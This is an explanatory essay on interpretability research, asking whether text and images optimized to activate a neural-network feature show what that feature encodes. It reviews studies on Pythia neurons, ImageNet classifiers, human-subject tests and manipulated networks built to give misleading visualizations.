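# Does text optimized to activate a feature show what the feature encodes?

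## The question and the two answers to it

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of it describes single parts of a network by what they respond to. One way to do this is *feature visualization*, in which a researcher picks a part and changes an input step by step until the part responds as strongly as possible. Researchers first succeeded with this in image networks. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), so the researcher builds a string of tokens instead of an image.

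One such string is "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example". In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) found it by searching for text that activates one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron also responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Its activation reaches 8.85 on the garbled string, compared with 7.34 on a readable string from the search that ends in "so for example".

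People don't write "for EX'd example", so it is unclear what a researcher may conclude from the higher activation it produces. On the *evidence reading*, the string shows what the neuron encodes: the neuron detects phrases that introduce an example, and the search found a way to combine more than one of them. On the *exploit reading*, the string scores high by producing responses that natural text does not produce, so a description based on it will be wrong about how the neuron responds to ordinary text. Both sides accept the measurement but disagree about what follows from it, partly because of the word "encodes".

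### Scores, examples and search

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every input token. An *activation* is one of these numbers, or the whole list as a vector $x$. A *neuron* is a unit that contributes a single number. Early interpretability work studied neurons, but many turned out to be *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the search for better units that followed. One candidate is a *direction*, a vector $v$ in the same space as $x$. The dot product $v \cdot x$ is the activation's score along that direction.

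A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that finds candidate directions. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up one direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by that entry. An *SAE latent* is one entry of $z$. Neurons, directions and latents all count as *features* when someone takes their scores to track a property of the input. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, separates the score from the property by defining a feature as a number and a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have. It calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

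The simplest way to describe a feature is to run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages that activate the feature most (the *max-activating examples*), and look for what they share. *Open Problems* notes that readers project familiar ideas onto the passages, that a different corpus can lead to a different description, and that even an arbitrary direction tends to yield a plausible story. Rare triggers are also hard to find this way. Thompson and colleagues discovered by search that their neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which they could otherwise have found only by scanning a large dataset.

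Searching over text is harder than searching over images because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. The usual method starts from a string, often a random one, and uses gradients to estimate how replacing the token at each position with any other token in the vocabulary would change the feature's score. This estimate is linear and often wrong, so the method uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then makes a batch of new strings, each with one token swapped, runs the model on them to get their real scores, keeps the best, and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds.

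Nothing in that loop favours readable text. Researchers measure readability with *cross-entropy*, which is higher the more unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the mean of $-\log p$ over the text's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. For twelve-token stretches of the Pile, a large text corpus, Thompson and colleagues found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, or a typical probability of 1 in 40 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The "EX'd" string has a cross-entropy of 7.25, or about 1 in 1,400. With a *fluency penalty*, the search instead maximizes $f(t) - \lambda H(t)$, where $f(t)$ is the feature's score on string $t$, $H(t)$ is the string's cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

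### Four meanings of "encodes"

Often "encodes" refers to a feature's *natural triggers*, the things that raise its score on natural text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned this into a testable claim. An explanation picks out a set of strings, and it is correct on a chosen collection of test inputs if the neuron is active on exactly the inputs in that set. They tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 had written highly rated explanations. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that the explanations picked out, and the explanations covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. An explanation can pass on one collection of test inputs and fail on another, so the choice of collection matters.

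A feature also has a *full response*, which is its value on every possible string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $2 \times 10^{56}$ strings of twelve tokens, and natural text makes up a tiny fraction of them. An optimized string gives the exact value of the full response for one input. That value is also a lower bound on the maximum, which may be higher because the search may have stopped at a local peak. No amount of natural text could overturn either fact.

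A feature's *downstream use*, meaning what later layers do with its score, is a separate matter. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but that pushes the model's output towards war when turned up by hand. Its inputs and outputs together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. They compared input-based and output-based descriptions for 100 SAE latents and found them similar in 41% of cases and not clearly related in 13%; in the remainder, one description generalized or completed the other. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a latent can also have a precise role in directing attention, the mechanism by which one position in the text draws on others, without matching a recognisable token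 in the input or output.

Testing whether the model uses what a feature encodes requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace one neuron's value with the value it takes on a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the role that the explanations gave them. Optimizing a string does not include such a test. It may also push the score higher than it ever was in training, and it is an open question whether later layers would treat that score as a stronger form of the same signal.

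Philosophers would add the feature's *trained function*. On teleosemantic theories of mind, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and a history of selection determines that function. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give the example of toads, whose perceptual states fire at small, dark, moving things because toads with such states were better at catching flies. They argue that training does for a language model what natural selection did for the toad, so the function of a configuration of weights lies in its role in lowering the training loss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) expresses more doubt that training is the relevant kind of selection, but says that learning alone is enough on some prominent theories.

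On either view, the relevant history is the model's training on text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training reinforces continuations because they are probable, so it cannot select against a fault that does not affect the loss. The argument concerns false or incoherent output, but it seems to carry over to strings like "for EX'd example": if the training text contained nothing similar, the response to them is a by-product of training on other text.

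Philosophers disagree about whether such a response counts as an error. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property when they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding counts a shift in the inputs as one way this can happen, but some teleosemantic theorists deny that such cases are misrepresentations. They hold that a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has correctly registered something small, dark and moving. A defender of the evidence reading could similarly argue that the odd string reveals what the Pythia neuron was tracking all along.

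So an optimized string is direct evidence about the full response, but any other conclusion requires a further assumption. A conclusion about natural triggers assumes that whatever raises the score in the string also explains how the score varies in ordinary text. A conclusion about downstream use assumes that later layers handle the string's activation as they handle natural ones. A conclusion about trained function assumes that the response helped to lower the loss. These assumptions can fail separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied "dead" latents, which had no description from natural examples because a public database recorded no activating text for them. They wrote prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses in the output. These prompts activated 62% of the latents that read the model's main running activation and 9.1% of those attached to the layers' internal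 networks. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker.

### An invented feature

A made-up example shows how far a feature's full response can stray from its natural triggers. Suppose a feature scores 5 when a passage contains a complete polite refusal, which takes ten tokens, and that an incomplete refusal scores nothing. Suppose also that, by an accident of the weights, each of certain stray tokens, such as fragments of computer code, adds 0.6 wherever it appears. If natural twelve-token passages contain at most one stray token, the feature can score only 0, 0.6, 5 or 5.6 on them, and anyone who looked at those scores would call it a refusal detector with a little noise.

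A search can fill all twelve positions with stray tokens, which gives $12 \times 0.6 = 7.2$ with no refusal. A string with a refusal has room for two stray tokens and gets $5 + 2 \times 0.6 = 6.2$. The maximum is thus a row of code fragments, and a researcher who described the feature from it would miss nearly everything the feature does on ordinary text.

The search would probably end up there even if the refusal had the higher peak activation. From a random start, each stray token immediately adds 0.6 to the activation, while the first nine tokens of a refusal add nothing. Thompson and colleagues report a milder version of this problem, in which a search that swaps one token at a time gets stuck when an improvement would require changing two tokens together.

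This result depends heavily on the numbers. If a refusal took one token, the best string would contain it and eleven stray tokens, for a score of 11.6, and a reader could still identify the concept. A fluency penalty with weight $\lambda$ can also make a plain refusal score higher than the row of fragments. If the fragments have a cross-entropy of 10 and the refusal has one of 4, the refusal wins when $5 - 4\lambda > 7.2 - 10\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ is above about 0.37.

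Each stray token also raises the score by 0.6 in ordinary text, but ordinary text never has twelve of them in a row. An exploit can therefore consist entirely of normal responses, added up in larger numbers than ordinary text ever produces.

### What each reading predicts

*Open Problems* treats every description of part of a network as a hypothesis that should be judged by whether it predicts the network's behaviour. The two readings lead to different predictions in four cases.

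The most obvious test uses natural inputs. On the evidence reading, a description drawn from optimized strings should predict the feature's scores on natural text that wasn't used to form the description. On the exploit reading, it should predict those scores badly, perhaps no better than a description of some other feature. The choice of text matters because, in the invented case, "detects code fragments" would predict the scores perfectly on any sample that happened to contain no refusals.

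The route through the network is harder to examine. A feature's score depends on units in earlier layers. A string that contains what the feature encodes should activate the same earlier units as natural examples do, whereas an exploit may produce the same score through units that natural examples don't activate. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that prompts optimized for their effect on a model's output rely on rarer tokens and have internal representations distinct from those of natural prompts. But gibberish will differ from prose somewhere inside a model whichever answer is right, so the difference matters here only if it lies on the path to the feature.

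If the string activates the feature because of a property of the text, a second model that tracks the same property should respond to it too, whereas a string that relies on an accident of one model's weights should affect only that model. This prediction is hard to test strictly because a single neuron in Pythia has no obvious counterpart in another network, so an experimenter must either find a matching feature or compare the two models' outputs. Two models trained on the same text could also share an accident.

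Another test is to delete tokens. If the evidence reading is right, removing the tokens that express the property should eliminate most of the score, and removing the rest should lower it only a little. If the exploit reading is right, the losses should not follow this pattern. In the row of code fragments, every token contributes the same 0.6. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar test on prompts optimized to reproduce the effect of a natural prompt, replacing one token at a time with a marker for unknown text. A replacement generally disturbed the optimized prompts more than the natural ones, contrary to the expectation that a few tokens would drive the output and the others could be ignored. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, however, finds that a few tokens, mostly nouns and punctuation, have outsized influence in both kinds of prompt. A string that needs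 all its tokens could be many small exploits or a compact statement in an odd vocabulary, and deletion can distinguish these only if someone has said beforehand which tokens ought to matter.

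## Synthetic and natural images as explanations of vision units

Both readings came up in image networks about ten years before anyone found the "EX'd" string. Early work optimized images to activate the outputs of classifiers, which are convenient targets because their trained function is known. Training raises the "starfish" output on photographs labelled as starfish and lowers it on the rest. If an optimized image shows what a unit encodes, the image that activates this output most should look something like a starfish.

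### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Their evolutionary algorithm stored the best image so far for each class, mutated one of the stored images at random, and kept the mutant for any class where AlexNet gave it higher confidence than the stored image. In one version each pixel mutated separately, which produced images like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across classes was only about 22%, but for 45 classes AlexNet labelled the static with at least 99% confidence. The other version evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation could change the whole pattern. These images were full of symmetry and repetition,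 and their median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to that for natural images.

The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures and mostly didn't get them, though a viewer who knows the class can often find part of the object. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control image is a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image only has to contain whatever distinguishes its class from the other 999, so the search need not produce the rest of the object. Water isn't part of a starfish, so the blue suggests that the starfish output depends partly on the background.

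When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements by hand, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to it. The invented refusal detector reached its maximum in the same way, through a row of stray tokens. A synthetic image of a remote control with a great many buttons presumably triggers AlexNet's ordinary response to buttons many more times than a photograph would.

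The paper also includes a version of the second-model test. When the researchers retrained the same architecture from a different random start, the second network gave 64% of the images the same label as the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs but learned from the same photographs, agreed on the label for about a fifth of the images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When the two networks with the same architecture agreed on a label, the one used to evolve the image was nearly always more confident. So the images seem to combine patterns that several networks learn from ImageNet with quirks of a single network.

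Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, but not $p(x)$, how likely the image itself is. Its boundaries divide up all possible images, including those unlike any photograph, so each class gets a huge region and its photographs fill only a small part of it. A search that moves away from the boundary can end up deep inside the region and far from every photograph, where the classifier's output was never tested in training.

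### What regularizers do to the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues also followed the gradient of the confidence directly, instead of using evolution, and still got mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. Adding a *regularizer*, a term or procedure that favours some images over others whatever the unit's response, made the images more recognizable and slightly lowered the confidence.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) developed the regularized method that later experiments on human viewers used. They applied it mainly to hidden channels of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. A channel applies one detector at every position in the image, and the search maximizes the channel's response over the whole image. Without regularization, they got noise and fine repeating patterns that don't occur in photographs. They suspect that this comes partly from layers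 that shrink the image as it passes through the network, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Long searches brought out some of what the channel detects, but the noise dominated.

One remedy penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, much as the fluency penalty for text penalizes cross-entropy. It suppresses noise but also genuine edges, which matters if the unit detects edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that patterns relying on exact pixel positions no longer reliably increase the activation. The strongest remedy is a *learned prior*. The researcher trains a second network on real images and restricts the search to images that this network can produce, or favours images that it rates as likely. Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they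 make it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the prior.

That problem affects milder regularizers too. The optimization balances the unit's activation against the regularizer's penalty, so a smooth picture of a snout may well activate the unit less than noise would. The snout's measured activation still shows that the unit responds to the picture, but the researcher chose the weight of the penalty, and a different weight might have produced a different picture.

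Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images are useful even when a dataset already contains real ones that activate the unit, because optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Dog eyes, for instance, nearly always appear on dog faces. If a unit responds only to eyes, its max-activating examples will include photographs of whole faces, and a viewer can't tell from them which part matters. An optimized image doesn't need to include the face if the eyes alone raise the score.

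This argument is most convincing when regularization is weak, but the pictures are also hardest to interpret then. A prior learned from photographs will tend to put the face back around the eyes. Olah and colleagues describe this trade-off as a spectrum from unregularized search to dataset examples, with realism and the risk of misleading correlations both increasing towards the dataset end.

A single optimized image can also be misleadingly incomplete. For one channel, optimization produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together and rewarded them for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised the description to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel broadly fitted this description,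 and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, rewarding variety can introduce unrelated details, including eyes. The deciding evidence came from the photographs, although the researchers who judged whether they fitted the description had also formed it.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) replaced that informal check with a *held-out natural test* of whether an explanation helps people predict a channel's response to photographs they haven't seen.

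The researchers ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the average response of each InceptionV1 channel they tested. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from near the top of the ranking and one from near the bottom, and chose the one that activated the channel more. Reference images for the same channel appeared on either side of the pair, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either other photographs from the two ends of the ranking or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. A third condition had no references. Participants learned the right answer after each trial.

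Ten people familiar with image networks did this for 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural references and 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones (margins are two standard errors). Without references, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). They were also more confident with natural references than with synthetic ones, and were about 3.7 seconds faster on correct trials.

A further experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. With the same set of references, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for natural images and 72 ± 4% for synthetic ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 73 ± 4% and 64 ± 5%, respectively. The experts were no better than the laypeople. In the first experiment, natural references also did better on nine channels that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret, so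 poorly chosen channels don't explain the gap between natural and synthetic images.

An average accuracy of 82% is hard to reconcile with a strong exploit reading, under which accuracy would be near chance. But the result also counts against the claim that synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to, at least for natural inputs. Accuracy varied widely between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with natural ones, while for another it was the other way round.

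The comparison is arguably unfair to synthetic images, because the natural references came from the same extremes of the same dataset as the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations to understand how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable if "encodes" refers to the natural inputs that activate a unit. The test is also easy in one respect, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking. Someone could pass it with a description that fails to predict which of two photographs from the middle of the ranking activates the unit more.

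The synthetic images almost always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural references did. To remove this difference, the researchers stopped the search as soon as an image matched the natural activation level. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. So the search can activate a channel as strongly as its best photographs do before anything recognizable appears, which happens at much higher activations. The early images may contain a faint version of the right pattern, which would support the evidence reading, but accuracy scores can't show whether they do. They also can't show whether synthetic images activate the channel through the same path in the network as photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues later investigated.

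### Covering part of a photograph

Participants can do well on the two-photograph task by knowing only what usually appears alongside the thing that activates a channel. This weakness bears directly on Olah and colleagues' argument. Suppose again that a channel responds only to dog eyes. A participant who sees nine photographs of dogs and wrongly concludes that the channel detects dog faces will still choose the right photograph nearly every time, because photographs that show a dog's eyes usually show its face too.

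In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The task uses the deletion test to check whether an explanation helps people identify which part of a natural input the activation depends on.

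The main experiment covered 18 channels and recruited 323 crowdworkers. The researchers analysed answers from the 50 participants in each of five conditions who passed the attention checks. Participants chose correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials without reference images and in 67 ± 4% with synthetic ones. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with natural photographs, with a mixture of natural and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred outside the most important region. Synthetic images were therefore not meaningfully more helpful than photographs.

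Even the seven points look small compared with what simple rules achieve without any information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives about 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied region. Careless crowdworkers don't seem to explain the results, because the two lead researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the two-photograph task online with 260 participants and again found a large gap. Participants scored 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones.

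Natural references thus lost their lead once participants had to say which part of the photograph mattered. Some of their advantage in the earlier task may have come from things that appear alongside the feature, such as the dog's face. The covering task may also have been too hard or too coarse to detect a difference between good explanations and mediocre ones. Each patch was 40% as wide as the image and covered 16% of its area, so a patch over a dog's eye would often hide much of the face as well. A proper test of the claim that synthesis can separate an eye from a face would need smaller patches. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patches' fixed size and shape limit how precisely they can cover the part that matters.

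Both experiments measure what people learn from an image, which may be less than the image contains. Participants with synthetic references agreed with each other relatively little in the covering task, and the researchers suspect that people interpret familiar photographs more consistently. Synthetic images could therefore have done worse in the two-photograph task partly because viewers had trouble interpreting them. Even so, a researcher who plans to describe a unit by looking at images has reason to rely on photographs first.

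### A diagonal in a diffusion model

For some features, though, the photographs may be harder to interpret than the optimized images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, describe a possible example in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They optimized images for latent 9984 of an SAE that earlier researchers had trained on one of the model's layers, and got delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right.

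The paper's conclusion calls this its most striking case because the latent's natural examples vary too much to reveal a shared concept. The results section more carefully describes the examples as having no object or texture in common but clearly sharing a composition along the same diagonal. So the pattern was visible in the natural images, and the optimized ones showed the researchers what to look for. That would be a real advantage of synthesis, but it could easily go undetected in the experiments with human participants, which averaged over dozens of channels.

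The search needed substantial adjustment. A latent can be active at different steps of the denoising process, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski first found up to three steps at which each latent was most often among the twenty most active, then optimized for each step separately. They started each search from an image the model generated with the chosen latent turned up, because every search that started from random noise during calibration ended in noise. They also tuned the regularizers by eye, adopting a new setting only when the pictures looked better. For another latent, stronger regularization turned a muddy texture into something like cables. Its natural examples also contain cables, which supports the view that the regularizer had helped the search escape a poor local maximum.

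They checked the diagonal in several ways:

- They repeated the search from different random seeds and at each of the selected denoising steps, and the strokes kept their direction.
- They compared the strokes with the latent's natural examples, which is where they found the shared composition.
- They looked at what the model generates when the latent is turned up. These images had no consistent diagonal, so the search probably didn't inherit it from its starting image.
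- They optimized single channels of the same layer without the SAE. One gave a jumble of fur, eyes and paws, and another gave butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the others. The method doesn't produce a coherent picture for every target.

These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one search, but they don't exclude a bias in the method. During calibration, latent 15 also produced diagonal strokes, in green. The layer may have two latents of this kind, or the search may tend towards diagonals. Running the search on random directions would help to decide between these explanations. The starting image can also remain visible after the search. At one step, a latent that otherwise produced human figures gave only plain pictures resembling the starting image.

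The activations don't settle the question either. The optimized images for the two single channels scored 14.3 and 11.7, against normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5, and the paper calls these results adversarial. The best image for latent 9984 scored 10.6, while its highest values in normal operation are 3 to 4. All three scores are roughly three or more times the normal values. The success differs from the failures in how the images look and how well they match the natural examples, and the people who judged the match had already seen the strokes.

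Szokalski and Modrzejewski say they kept their evaluation qualitative because no accepted measure of human interpretability exists. They could have measured it with Borowski and colleagues' task, by showing people the strokes and asking which of two new images activates latent 9984 more. A simpler test would be to mirror the natural examples from left to right. Mirroring keeps an image's objects, colours and textures but reverses the direction of its diagonal, so the latent's activation should drop if it responds to the diagonal's direction.

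## Visualizations that take a different route through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which synthetic images activate a unit through different paths than photographs do, then looked for signs of the same difference in an unaltered network. They also proved that a function's maximum gives little information about its other values.

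### Building a network with false visualizations

The first construction starts from a trained InceptionV1 and two of its units, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts. It adds a unit meant to respond to feathers in photographs but show a donut when visualized. This requires a small added classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a feature visualization search. Let $F$ and $D$ be the nonnegative responses of the feather and donut units, and let $k$ be a constant at least as large as either response can get. The new unit's response is $A = \max(0, D - kE) + \max(0, F + kE - k)$.

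For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and the second equals $F$. For a search image, $E = 0$, so the first term equals $D$ and the second is zero. Suppose $k = 100$. A photograph with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$ gives $A = 8$, while a search image with $F = 3$ and $D = 20$ gives $A = 20$. The search only follows the gradient of $D$, so it produces an image of a donut.

This works only if the classifier recognizes search images at every stage. They are easy to recognize because a search starts from random noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images saved at different points in searches, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. They then added a copy of the circuit for every output in the last layer and shuffled the visualizations, so that visualizing a class produced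 another class's image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced the donut unit with a filter containing a picture of the Mona Lisa, the search produced the Mona Lisa.

The second construction needs no classifier. It relies on visualizations producing higher activations than photographs do, a difference Borowski and colleagues had found to be about tenfold. Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit in one layer of ResNet-50, another image network, an extra term that stays at zero for photographs and takes effect only at activations above their range. Optimizing a visualization pushes the activation above that range, where the extra term dominates. All 512 units in the layer then had almost identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

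The false visualizations show images that do activate the altered units, such as synthetic donuts, but they misrepresent which natural images activate those units. An auditor who distrusts a model's supplier therefore can't rely on feature visualization alone. But someone built these units deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

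Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations also take a different route through an unaltered InceptionV1 by comparing the units that visualizations and photographs activate before the network's class outputs. A good visualization of a "cat" output should activate units for things like paws, as photographs of cats do.

They ran pairs of images through the network and, at each layer, calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of activations. This measure ranks the values within each set and compares the rankings. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For each layer they obtained three averages:

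- $r_{\text{same}}$, for two photographs of the same class
- $r_{\text{diff}}$, for two photographs of different classes
- $r_{\text{vis}}$, for a photograph and a visualization of the same class

They then rescaled the third average to $(r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}})/(r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}})$. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if $r_{\text{same}}$ were 0.30, $r_{\text{diff}}$ 0.20 and $r_{\text{vis}}$ 0.22, the score would be 0.2.

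The researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared a sample of image pairs, because comparing every pair of validation photographs at all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

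A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail this test. In response, the researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Two photographs of the same class from either dataset were still much more alike inside the network than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers. A modest shift away from the training images therefore doesn't explain the result. But this control compares unusual photographs with each other, and they may be unusual in the same way. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be more informative. If the drawings also scored near 0, a low score would be weak evidence that an image lacks what the output detects.

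Some difference in the early layers is expected, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have different edges and colours from a photograph. They base their objection on the middle and later layers, where earlier research had found units for object parts. Even in those layers, the measure has two weaknesses.

One problem is that the correlation seems to depend on where things are in the image. The largest layer contributes 802,816 values to each comparison because every channel has a value at every position. Photographs tend to have one object near the middle, whereas visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, so the correlation could be low even if the same channels are active in both. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would remove this problem.

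The other is that the measure gives equal weight to every unit in a layer, including those with little influence on the output. Suppose that a cat output depends on units for fur, ears and paws, and that the search fills the image with fur. The fur units would be extremely active and the others nearly inactive, so the activations would differ greatly from those for a photograph even though the visualization used part of the normal route. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated patterns seem to have worked this way. Low correlation can't distinguish this case from one in which the search has found units that play no part in the response to photographs. One way to tell them apart would be to switch off the units that contribute most to the output's response to the visualization and check whether its response to photographs also falls.

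The check is more useful for rejecting a visualization method than for approving one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would easily pass the check but could still mislead a viewer into thinking the unit detects cows.

There is reasonable evidence that visualizations of class outputs in one network produce unusual activations in the layers before the output, but much weaker evidence that they bypass what the output normally detects. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment did learn something from synthetic images about which natural images activate a unit, though they learned more from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images' different route through the network may explain this gap. Nobody has tested this by checking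 whether people do worst on the units whose visualizations produce the least natural activations.

### What a maximum reveals about other values

The theoretical part of the paper is about when a visualization is guaranteed to be informative. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that assigns each input a value between 0 and 1. It also assumes a perfect search, which finds and reports the inputs with the highest and lowest values, along with those values. A user then applies some rule to predict $f$ at every other input.

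Without further knowledge, the user can guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the main theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, even if the user knows that $f$ is a neural network, consists of straight pieces, or never decreases. For any such function, another function of the same type has the same visualization, and the rule's error on that second function is at least half the range for some input.

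An example with a single input variable $x$ between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose the search finds a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. These results fit a function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1. They also fit a function that rises steadily to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$, the user can't tell whether the value is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

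Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little:

- If $f$ is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, the guaranteed worst-case error is still at least a quarter of the range.
- If the user knows a limit on how steeply $f$ can change, values near the maximum must be high. In the example, a limit of 1 forces $f$ to be the straight line from 0 to 1, but a limit of 2 already allows both of the functions above.
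- If $f$ is a straight line in one variable, the two reported points determine it completely. With two variables this can fail. Both $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ have a minimum at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ one is 1 and the other is 0.

The theorem shows that finding a unit's maximum is not enough to understand the unit. It is less damaging to how researchers actually use visualizations, because it concerns the worst error over all possible inputs, including noise, while a claim about natural triggers only has to hold for natural inputs. It also doesn't establish how common the problematic functions are. Even the version for trained networks requires only that some training set would produce the function, and that set need not resemble ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units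 that visualizations describe well.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to a unit's top natural examples as well as to synthetic images, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ nearly everywhere else.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from visualizations. For 84 units, the researchers measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during a search that started from a photograph. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to interpretability, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

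### Replies and further manipulations

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends the layer-by-layer check as a test for new visualization methods. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the check using Pearson correlation, confirms that conventional visualizations do badly, and reports a method that passes. This method starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and uses a penalty to keep the activations in a chosen layer close to those of the original photograph. Inside the network, the resulting images resemble photographs of the target class more closely, on average, than those photographs resemble each other.

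This shows that a search can raise a unit's activation along a largely natural route. It is weaker evidence that the images are good explanations, because the method directly rewards similar internal activations, so a test of that similarity is bound to favour it. One of the paper's examples also calls for caution. Accentuating the "school bus" output in a photograph of an iguana adds features of a school bus, although the photograph suppresses that output. To address this, the paper shows changes only where a separate method finds that the original image already affected the unit. Human participants predicted activations with 58.4% accuracy when given accentuated images, 55.9% with max-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but the standard errors are about five points, so the lead over photographs is hard to rely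 on.

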